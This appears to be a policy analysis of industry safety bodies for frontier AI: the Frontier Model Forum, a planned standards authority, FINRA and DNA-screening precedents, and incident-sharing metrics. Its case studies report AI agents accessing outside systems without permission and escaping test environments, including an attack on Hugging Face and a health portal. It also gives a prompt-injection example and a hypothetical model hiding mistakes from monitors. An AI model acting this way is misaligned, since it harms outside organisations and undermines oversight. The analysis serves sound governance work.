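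The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) keeps some of its guidance private. Information shared among its members has helped it write "emerging practice documents for model outputs", which concern dual-use prompts about biology and hacking. A developer has to decide, for example, how much detail its model should give about how a toxin enters a cell. There is a good reason to restrict such guidance, because attackers can use a document that marks the line between safe and dangerous answers to choose which prompts to try. But outsiders can't tell whether the line is in a sensible place. The FMF could publish the principles and withhold only the examples.

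The FMF's public brief on agents gives a fair idea of how specific its advice is. As Meserole summarises it, an agent has four layers to protect: the model, the harness (the software built around the model), the environment the agent runs in and the outside tools it can use. He also recommends giving an agent only the powers its task requires, and warns against the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An assistant that reads its user's inbox, opens web pages and sends email has all three. A stranger could hide text on a web page telling the assistant to forward the inbox. That attack fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three.

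| Meserole's advice | What an inspector could check | What the firm can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Protect each of the four layers | Whether the firm has controls for each | How strong they are |
| Limit an agent to what its task needs | The agent's permissions against its task | What the task needs |
| In higher-risk uses, keep the three powers apart | The agent's settings, with a yes or no for each power | Which uses are higher-risk |
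| Balance security against usability | Very little | Almost everything |

An inspector could therefore find out what a firm has done, but could rarely conclude that it had failed. Even the most precise rule, the one about the three powers, is only "one mitigation" among several. This is reasonable in a brief about what Meserole calls an open research problem. The FMF could make the rule checkable by writing that no agent with access to customer records may both open outside web pages and send outside messages unless a person approves each message. An inspector could then plant a hidden instruction on a web page and check whether the agent sends a message without approval.

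The rule about the three powers is also aimed at outsiders who hijack an agent. About five weeks after the brief appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had hijacked them. Controls on the environment are more relevant to that case. A revised brief could cover agents that test those controls themselves in much more detail.

A formal standard could settle some of the questions that the briefs leave open. INCITS, an American committee that writes information technology standards, has a project numbered 594 on managing the risks unique to frontier AI. Meserole cited it as part of the effort to standardise developers' frameworks and said that the FMF contributes to standards work, though he did not specify the FMF's role in this project. In May 2026 the project still had a draft number. Accredited American standards committees have to seek a balance of interests, invite public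 comment, respond to objections and hear appeals. The FMF doesn't have to do any of this when it publishes a brief, which is partly why it can publish one so much faster. Briefs and standards complement each other well if firms try out the advice in a brief first and the parts that work go into the standard.

### The precedent in DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have had a shared protocol for much longer. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, because a customer refused by one company could try another. Under its protocol, members screen both the customer and the DNA sequence. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order, and the company may ask what the DNA is for or refuse to make it. Members also keep records for years in case investigators need them.

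Order screening is far easier to check than advice about balancing security and usability, because a company either screened an order or did not, and anyone with a plausible identity can place a test order. The screening protocol has also lasted, and the consortium issued its third version in 2024.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The protocol could stop a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers outside the consortium also save the cost of screening. Much of that cost is the time experts spend reviewing harmless orders that resemble dangerous ones, and it doesn't fall when DNA gets cheaper to make. The price advantage of not screening may therefore grow.

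Membership does not guarantee that the screening works, either. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them, including consortium members, shipped the DNA. The test challenged the suppliers' checks on sequences more than their checks on customers, because the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation.

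Governments can pressure suppliers that stay outside through their customers. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The same method could work for frontier AI. A hospital or ministry buying an AI service can ask whether the developer follows the shared guidance, even if the developer has never joined the body that wrote it. The method won't work on open-weight models that people download for free, because there is no sale to attach a condition to.

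### The plan for a Standards Authority

Three of the FMF's members want a body with a wider remit than the DNA consortium's. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

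His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA and that it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The other leading developers had different models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the aviation regulator can ground a plane, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the one for atomic energy.

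The White House considered a version under the SEC and drafted an executive order. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry first. The three had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown (The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

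Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. Defining the promises may be the most useful task, because a promise to test "thoroughly" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what that involves.

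SAFA's powers are much less clear. Stan notes that nobody has set out how it would enforce anything. Its planners had not agreed on whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them properly, but the planners had not worked out how to divide the testing. Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations, though a developer could be brought in later if one of its models reached SAFA's threshold.

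| | FMF | SAFA, as planned | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Passing reports between members and writing guidance | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Writing and enforcing rules for brokers |
| Who has to join | Nobody | Undecided | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public |
| Government supervisor | None | None for now | SEC |
| How it learns of failures | Members volunteer them | Undecided | It can demand records |
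| Penalties | None for how members run their business | Undecided | Fines, suspension and expulsion |

The comparison with FINRA therefore overstates SAFA's power. FINRA's members obey it because federal law makes most brokers join and the SEC backs its authority, whereas a developer that disliked SAFA's standards could presumably leave and keep selling its models. Congress could change this. Federal energy regulators oversee NERC in much the same way as the SEC oversees FINRA, so Kahn's claim that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator is too strong. Still, an AI body would probably need its own law to have comparable powers.

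FINRA also has many critics, despite those powers. A former head of enforcement there said that its fines were too low, and that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. According to one consultancy, FINRA labelled no brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although the consultancy thought at least 13 were risky enough to deserve it. The consultancy has an interest in finding fault, because it advises firms that litigate over securities, but that doesn't easily explain a count of zero.

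SAFA was due to open around the turn of the year. One news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but neither the three companies nor any major news outlet had confirmed it by early December. The founders may also need it less than they did. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside each developer and a government power to halt development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". By that reasoning, SAFA, a voluntary body he helped found, cannot ensure universal compliance, though it could still write the detailed standards that such a law would need.

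A person who had worked with the FMF was more doubtful, telling The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new bodies that don't solve the problem. Before creating another one, the founders should at least be able to explain why the FMF could not do the work. One good reason is that if the FMF tried to bind its members, it might lose Meta and everything its engineers report. Meta belongs to the FMF, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

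### Who should write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a related argument about Amodei's proposals for Congress, saying that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks does not oppose every such body. In July he thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct regulation.

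The arithmetic supports him up to a point. A yearly review costing 10 million dollars would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning 20 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning 50 million. The large developer might welcome a rule requiring the review, despite the expense, because it would cost a small rival relatively more.

The obvious answer is to exempt small developers, but the effect depends on how the rule defines them. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would apply to a developer only if its models are very large and it also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hassabis would use a model's test scores instead, so a start-up that built a very capable model cheaply would face a full review. His rule is more closely tied to the danger a model poses,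 while Anthropic's would burden newcomers less. A body could use Hassabis's rule and charge for the review in proportion to revenue, which would answer most of Sacks's objection.

A standard can hurt rivals by excluding their products as well as by raising their costs. For example, a seemingly sensible requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release would rule out every open-weight model. There may be a safety case for such a rule at some level of capability, but companies that sell access to closed models should not decide whether there is.

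Companies can use a private standards body to block a competing product. In 1980, a private fire safety association in the United States was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that a steel conduit maker sued over the vote had no immunity from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely turned the association's code into law.

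The best reply to Gomez is that only the leading developers see how their models fail in training and how customers abuse them, and they employ most of the people who can test such models well. Standards written without them would probably be vague or impossible to follow. Hassabis expects the body to develop its first tests in consultation with developers and later to build its own secret tests, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

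But this is a reason to involve developers, not to give them the deciding vote. Government testers and independent evaluators have also found flaws that developers missed. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that money from outside the industry fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", that developers pay for shared testing tools, and that institutions with a public-interest record carry out the evaluations. They compare the alternative to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

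Their plan also ties developers' funding to guaranteed access for several years, so that a developer cannot quietly withdraw either. Based on the available descriptions of SAFA, this is a better design. Its weakness is that it relies on money from outside the industry without identifying a source, and governments have been unreliable payers. A cheaper compromise would let developers draft and comment on a standard, while a panel without ties to them votes on the final text and publishes its reasons.

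### Judging members and hearing their secrets

If the same body issues safety certificates and receives reports of faults, a developer has a reason to delay reporting until its certificate is renewed. Suppose a certificate is due for renewal in March, and in February the developer's engineers discover that their model can hide its mistakes from the software that monitors it. They suspect that other developers' models can too. If the developer waits until April to report the fault, its competitors could run models with the same fault for two months without knowing.

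FINRA avoids this problem by demanding records. That works fairly well for brokers, because their trades leave records in a known form and an inspector knows what to request. A strange result in an AI laboratory may exist only in a message between two engineers, which no inspector would think to request. Demanding records is a good way to find the failures that rule-makers expected, but other failures usually come to light because someone chose to mention them.

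Australia is about to face this problem. In November 2026 its government announced a frontier AI regulator that could impose significant penalties and would require developers to report incidents quickly. A review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, published the same day, recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not address limited-use protection, which restricts what officials may do with the information in a report. Without this protection, developers' lawyers will probably limit every report to what the law requires.

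Anthropic's draft bill has a narrower version of the conflict. It would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of the most serious kinds. Engineers may become somewhat more guarded with evaluators as a result, but a danger of this size justifies the requirement, and limiting it to a few defined risks keeps this effect small.

For everything less urgent, separate bodies are safer. SAFA could set standards and approve auditors, while the FMF continued to receive reports and sent SAFA only the general patterns. For the separation to be real, the two would need different staff, and SAFA's auditors should have no right to read what members send one another through the FMF.

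The drawback of separation is that SAFA might certify a model that the FMF's staff know to be faulty. To prevent this, the developer could be required to give SAFA a statement before each renewal, signed by a senior executive, listing every serious flaw that it knows about and has not repaired. A developer that disclosed a flaw could still get its certificate if it had a credible plan to repair it, but one that lied would lose its certificate. Because the developer would have to tell SAFA about the flaw anyway, telling competitors in February would not further hurt its chances of renewal in March.

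The certificate should also reward developers for finding and reporting flaws. If auditors count each report against the developer that sent it, the developer that looks hardest for flaws will appear to be the least safe. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, since models change so quickly. An auditor could check, without knowing what the alerts were about, that a developer has named engineers to receive them, that the engineers act on them within a set time, and that employees can report a problem without asking the sales department.

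## Testing whether the body works

The firms that pay for an intermediary body and the officials who rely on it will want to know whether its alerts have prevented harm, but most such bodies report something easier to count. An auditor can confirm that a developer's engineers open every alert within a day and still not know whether any alert has prevented harm.

### What activity figures miss

The numbers of members, meetings and items shared show that people use the exchange, but not that it makes anyone safer. A body could increase its count of items shared tenfold by sending ten jailbreaks in ten separate notices instead of a single notice.

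More sharing does not always bring more benefit, as Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) shows. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses AIS to exchange threat indicators with companies and other agencies. Participation and the volume of information shared both rose in 2019 and 2020, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

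A body for frontier AI could easily produce impressive incident totals. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that independent evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Most had caused no known harm in the real world. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests, 500,000 tests will produce 5,000 incidents, and doubling the tests will double the incidents without any change in the model.

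### Measures that come closer to benefit

| Measure | What to calculate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Hours from when the sender's staff recognise a problem to when recipients can read about it | It leaves out the weeks before anyone recognised the problem |
| Exposed firms reached | Firms that received the notice, as a share of all firms with the same weakness | Nobody may know how many firms have the weakness |
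| Firms that act | Exposed recipients that repaired something, as a share of all exposed recipients | A token change counts as much as a full repair |
| Repeat incidents avoided | Later attempts that failed because a firm had acted on a notice | Nobody can observe an attack that never came |
| False alarms | Notices that proved wrong or irrelevant, and the staff time they cost | Staff can reach zero by waiting until they are certain |
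| Losses from leaks | Unrepaired weaknesses that outsiders obtained, and the harm that followed | The body may never discover a leak |

A body could improve its score on any one of these measures without helping its members, so it should report them together. For instance, if staff wait for certainty, false alarms will fall but the time to notice will rise.

Because leaks are rare, past losses are a poor guide to the risk. Cyber Management Alliance's *Major Cyber Attacks, Data Breaches, Ransomware Attacks in July 2026* (2026) lists a breach of the Homeland Security Information Network, a US government platform for sharing security information, in which hackers reached sensitive data. The platform's record of losses may have looked excellent until then. A more useful measure is the number of unrepaired weaknesses the body has on file at any time. If a thief takes reports of 200 weaknesses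 and members have already repaired 190, the other ten can still do damage.

### A scorecard for 40 notices

In this invented example, a body's six member firms send 40 notices in a year, each to the other five firms. Six notices are false alarms. The other 34 describe real problems and apply to a total of 90 exposed firms, counting a firm once for each notice that applies to it.

| | Notices | Exposed firms, counted once per notice |
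|---|---|---|
| Sent | 40 | |
| Described a real problem | 34 | 90 |
| Told the recipient something new | 22 | 50 |
| Led the recipient to repair something | 14 | 27 |
| Led to a repair before any known attack on that recipient | 9 | 15 |
| Led to a repair that later stopped a real attempt | 4 | 5 |

A notice is included in the middle column if it helped even one firm, so that column is the more flattering of the two. The body could truthfully announce that 14 of its 40 notices, or 35 per cent, led to security improvements. But firms learned of a weakness they had not known about 50 times, and made a repair only 27 times. The director should find out what happened in the other 23 cases. Some firms may have judged the danger too small to justify a repair, and others may have sent the notice to someone who could not act on it.

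Of the 27 repairs, 12 came after an attacker had already used the weakness against the firm. The body can check its records to see whether it could have done better in these cases. A reporting deadline would help if the sender had waited three weeks to share the weakness, but faster notices would have made no difference if attackers found it before any member did.

At the end of the year, this body can claim that nine notices gave at least one firm time to make a repair, and that four of those notices stopped recorded attack attempts. It cannot claim to have prevented nine incidents, because nobody may have planned to attack those firms, and some of them might have found the weakness on their own. It should also count the six false alarms. If each took an engineer four hours at each of five firms, together they took 120 hours, which seems worthwhile given the attempts stopped, unless engineers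 have begun to ignore the notices.

The body could estimate how often firms would have found a problem without its notices. For minor weaknesses, and with the members' consent, the staff could randomly choose some recipients to get a notice a week later than the rest. If most of the late group had already found the problem by the time the notice arrived, the notices were adding little. The staff should never delay an urgent warning for this purpose, so the experiment would not show how useful the most important notices are.

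### What cyber threat sharing has shown

CISA created AIS in 2016 to let computers exchange threat indicators in near real time. It has had more official scrutiny than most such exchanges. The inspector general's 2024 audit found that participation fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, The Record reports. Indicator sharing fell by 93 per cent over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

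If volume had fallen in proportion to participation, it would have dropped by 56 per cent. The actual drop was much steeper, which fits CISA's explanation that part of the decline came from a federal partner that had stopped sharing. One large contributor can evidently supply most of the information in an exchange, and a body with six members would be at least as vulnerable to losing such a contributor.

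The auditors also criticised CISA for weak outreach. The Washington Times (2024) puts more emphasis on security concerns involving CISA itself. CISA moved to a new version of the system in March 2022, and some participants may not have thought the switch worth the trouble. The auditors also complained that CISA could not identify what the programme cost. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected to how they linked this to the fall in participation. The objection seems reasonable, since a bank is unlikely to disconnect from a useful service because of the provider's bookkeeping.

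Defenders of AIS say the participant count understates its reach. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, points out that thousands of companies belong to ISACs, which pass the indicators on. In an earlier dispute, critics in Congress seized on a figure of six participants, and The Cipher Brief replied that more than 240 organisations were connected to the server and that many of them redistributed what they received. Both have a point about reach, but neither figure measures how many companies used the indicators to block an attack.

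The quality of the information may have mattered more than any of this. DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's earlier audit, found limited progress in improving quality during the years when participation was rising, and recommended that CISA upgrade the system and hire the staff it needed. Participants may have left because they seldom received information they could use. The audits don't establish this, because they relied on records and interviews and did not follow the firms that left.

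The most recent audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), concluded that CISA had met the requirements of the 2015 Act but had no final plan for AIS after the Act expired. The audit covers 2023 and 2024, according to HSToday's *OIG*. An agency can comply with an information-sharing law without anyone knowing how many attacks the sharing has stopped.

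Research on ISACs relies heavily on people's opinions. In a survey of security executives by the consulting firm PwC (2016), 45 per cent said that collaboration had led them to exchange more actionable information with ISACs, compared with 50 per cent for industry peers and 39 per cent for government. Respondents were judging arrangements they had chosen to join, and they could call information actionable without having acted on it. The survey is also ten years old.

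NIAC (2004), a council that advises the US government on infrastructure, examined the centers' business models, finances, analysis and reach. It drew heavily on work by the ISACs' own council, so the centers supplied much of the evidence about themselves. *The landscape of European ISACs in 2023* (Zalewska-Czajczyńska and Popow, 2024) used a questionnaire in English and Polish, which is a sensible way to learn how centers are organised but a poor way to measure how many attacks they prevented.

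Contributors to Lawfare, an online journal on security and law, proposed collecting success stories to persuade more organisations to join, since most still didn't belong to a formal exchange. A well-documented story can prove that a warning once stopped an attack, but not how often this happens, because nobody collects the warnings that arrived late or went unread.

A better study would compare firms' losses before and after they joined an ISAC with losses at similar firms that joined later. This would still be imperfect, since a firm may join just as it starts taking security more seriously. An ISAC with several hundred members could learn something from such a study, but a body with six members is too small for one and will have to examine its cases one by one.

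### The agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed cases in which models under evaluation had accessed outside systems without permission. Four of the developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had used the same evaluator, Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), so the cases are a fair test of whether competitors warn each other.

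Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models had been told they had no internet access, but did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. A post by OpenAI (2026) describes the same mistake, along with separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) gives Meta's account, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) gives Google's.

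The attack on Hugging Face was different because OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment. The incident began on 7 May, during a test of an unreleased model, according to Forlini (2026). OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic also discovered a fourth case of its own, from January.

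| Case | Happened | Found | Told to others | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | ITPro gives no date | September |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | May | By 29 July | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | May | By late July | Meta, late July | 5 August |
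| Google's model at Irregular | May | By late July | Google, late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July, after warning signs from May | July, by both firms | Each other, by 21 July | Hugging Face, the week before 21 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at the British institute | From 25 July | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |

The accounts disagree on some points. Constantin dates the incidents at Irregular to May, while Anthropic dates its earliest to April. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all of them to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that its three incidents each involved a different one. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", but an outsider can't check without seeing the records.

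The number of incidents also depends on whether one counts affected firms or causes. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. Counting causes is more useful to a body that wants to prevent repeats. Four notices about Irregular's mistake would then count as one finding that affected four firms.

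### Whether an earlier notice would have helped

The events at OpenAI, Meta and Google were over by the end of May, and Anthropic did not find the problem until 24 July, so even an instant warning from Anthropic could not have prevented them. At least 59 days passed between OpenAI's incident at Irregular and the day OpenAI heard about it. Anthropic had known about the fault for only the last five of those days, so most of the delay came before anyone had information to share.

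Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that detection was slow in all the cases known by early August, taking several days at best and sometimes weeks or months. An intermediary body can't speed up detection by passing messages faster, though it could circulate advice on monitoring tests.

A warning can still lead firms to look for problems they have missed. Anthropic began reviewing its tests two days after OpenAI's post about Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular the following Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. This is about the best evidence from 2026 that warnings between developers work, although the warning that prompted the review was public.

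An earlier warning might therefore have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. If its staff had recognised the pattern in mid-June and told the other FMF members, Anthropic might have run the same search five weeks earlier. The breaches would already have happened, but the victims would have learned of them sooner. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed.

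OpenAI might also have avoided the attack on Hugging Face by acting on the signs itself, without an intermediary. The same may be true of other incidents. One of OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), about a month after the first signs. Another developer could have helped only by recognising the pattern from its own tests and telling OpenAI how serious it was.

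If Anthropic had caught its January case at once and told others to check that their test environments were really closed, they would have had about three months to do so before the incidents at Irregular began. But Anthropic missed the case even when it went looking in July, because it relied on an AI agent to search the records.

The tests at the British institute began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning, but the warning did not prevent them from going wrong. The institute had given the models internet access on purpose, so a warning about accidental access would have seemed irrelevant. It has since identified a possible cause, which is that nobody told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet. Anthropic published similar advice about explaining which systems are in scope on 30 July, two days after the institute had detected the problem. For this advice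 to have helped, Anthropic would have had to work it out and send it to the institute within a day of finding its own incidents. The institute is also not party to the FMF's agreement.

The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later. A deadline for notices would clearly have shortened that delay, but it probably would not have reduced the harm, since the tests had already stopped.

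The record on reach is worse because nobody outside Irregular could say how many firms its mistake had affected. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular says it waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own report, out of respect for their processes. A company that depends on those customers for work can hardly be expected to do otherwise. An agreement between developers and evaluators should therefore settle in advance whom the evaluator warns and when.

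### Whether the developers used the Forum's channel

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has an agreement that covers model autonomy, and in May it recommended voluntary sharing of near misses and other early warnings. A discovery that a supposedly closed test environment was open is close to what that recommendation covers. Yet neither Anthropic's post of 30 July nor OpenAI's posts on the incidents mention the FMF.

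The order of events also suggests that the channel played little part. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI says it learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. If Anthropic had alerted the other members on 24 July, OpenAI would probably have asked Irregular about its tests before the 29th. Meta also heard from Irregular and confirmed its case only after a press report, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026).

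None of this proves that firms didn't use the channel, because they may leave confidential exchanges out of public posts. But they have mentioned it on other occasions. OpenAI publicly confirmed that it took part in the exchange on adversarial distillation, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. Firms have more reason to publicize working together against copiers than working together on their own mistakes, so the contrast is only suggestive.

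OpenAI's plans after the incidents are somewhat better evidence. It promised clearer processes for notifying others and said it would bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers. It also told ITPro that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that OpenAI was writing a framework. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. These steps are sensible, but firms satisfied with how they already shared information would have needed them less.

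The FMF could answer much of the question without revealing any reports. It would only need to say whether any member sent a notice about uncontained agents between 7 May and 30 July and, if so, how long it took to reach the other members.

### What a reviewer would need to see

A reviewer could calculate most of the scorecard from the body's log if the log records when each problem occurred, when someone recognised it, when each recipient opened the notice and what the recipient did. For a sample of notices, the reviewer should compare the recipients' replies with their engineers' repair records, because a manager may report a repair that nobody has made.

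The log omits whatever members chose not to send, so the reviewer also needs access to a sample of each member's internal incident records. Suppose the reviewer reads 50 records and finds ten that the agreement asked members to share, but members shared only four of them. The body would then be receiving about 40 per cent of what it should, however well it handled those reports. Members will resist giving this access more than any other request.

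Such access has a precedent. Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review its July incidents with access to all the transcripts, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) repeated the plan in August. Before METR had reported anything, preparing transcripts for the review led Anthropic's staff to discover the January case, which the company's own search had missed.

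The reviewer would also need lists of the evaluators and other suppliers that members use. With these lists, the body's staff could have learned in July that at least four members used Irregular, and asked each whether it had checked. Members may consider their choice of supplier confidential, but the reviewer and a few of the body's staff can see the lists without passing them to competitors.

The body should choose its measures before the year begins, or it will be tempted to publish only the flattering ones. It can publish yearly figures for all members combined, such as the median time to notice and the number of late notices. It should not publish the slowest firm's time, because journalists would try to guess which of the six firms it was. Monthly figures are also risky, since anyone could identify the firm behind a single failure in July by checking that month's news. Figures based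 on only one or two firms should go to the board and the reviewer but not into the public report.

Combined totals do not fully protect members from each other. Any firm can subtract its own figures from the total, and if five of six firms pooled theirs, they could work out the sixth's. The agreement should forbid members from doing this. The reviewer should record times and outcomes rather than keep copies of the reports, because a court might later demand those copies.

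A body can often safely publish causes well before totals. In late July or early August, it could have announced, without naming Irregular or any developer, that a test environment its operators believed to be closed had an open internet connection, and asked everyone running such tests to check theirs. Smaller developers and other evaluators could have acted on this more than six weeks before Google confirmed its case.
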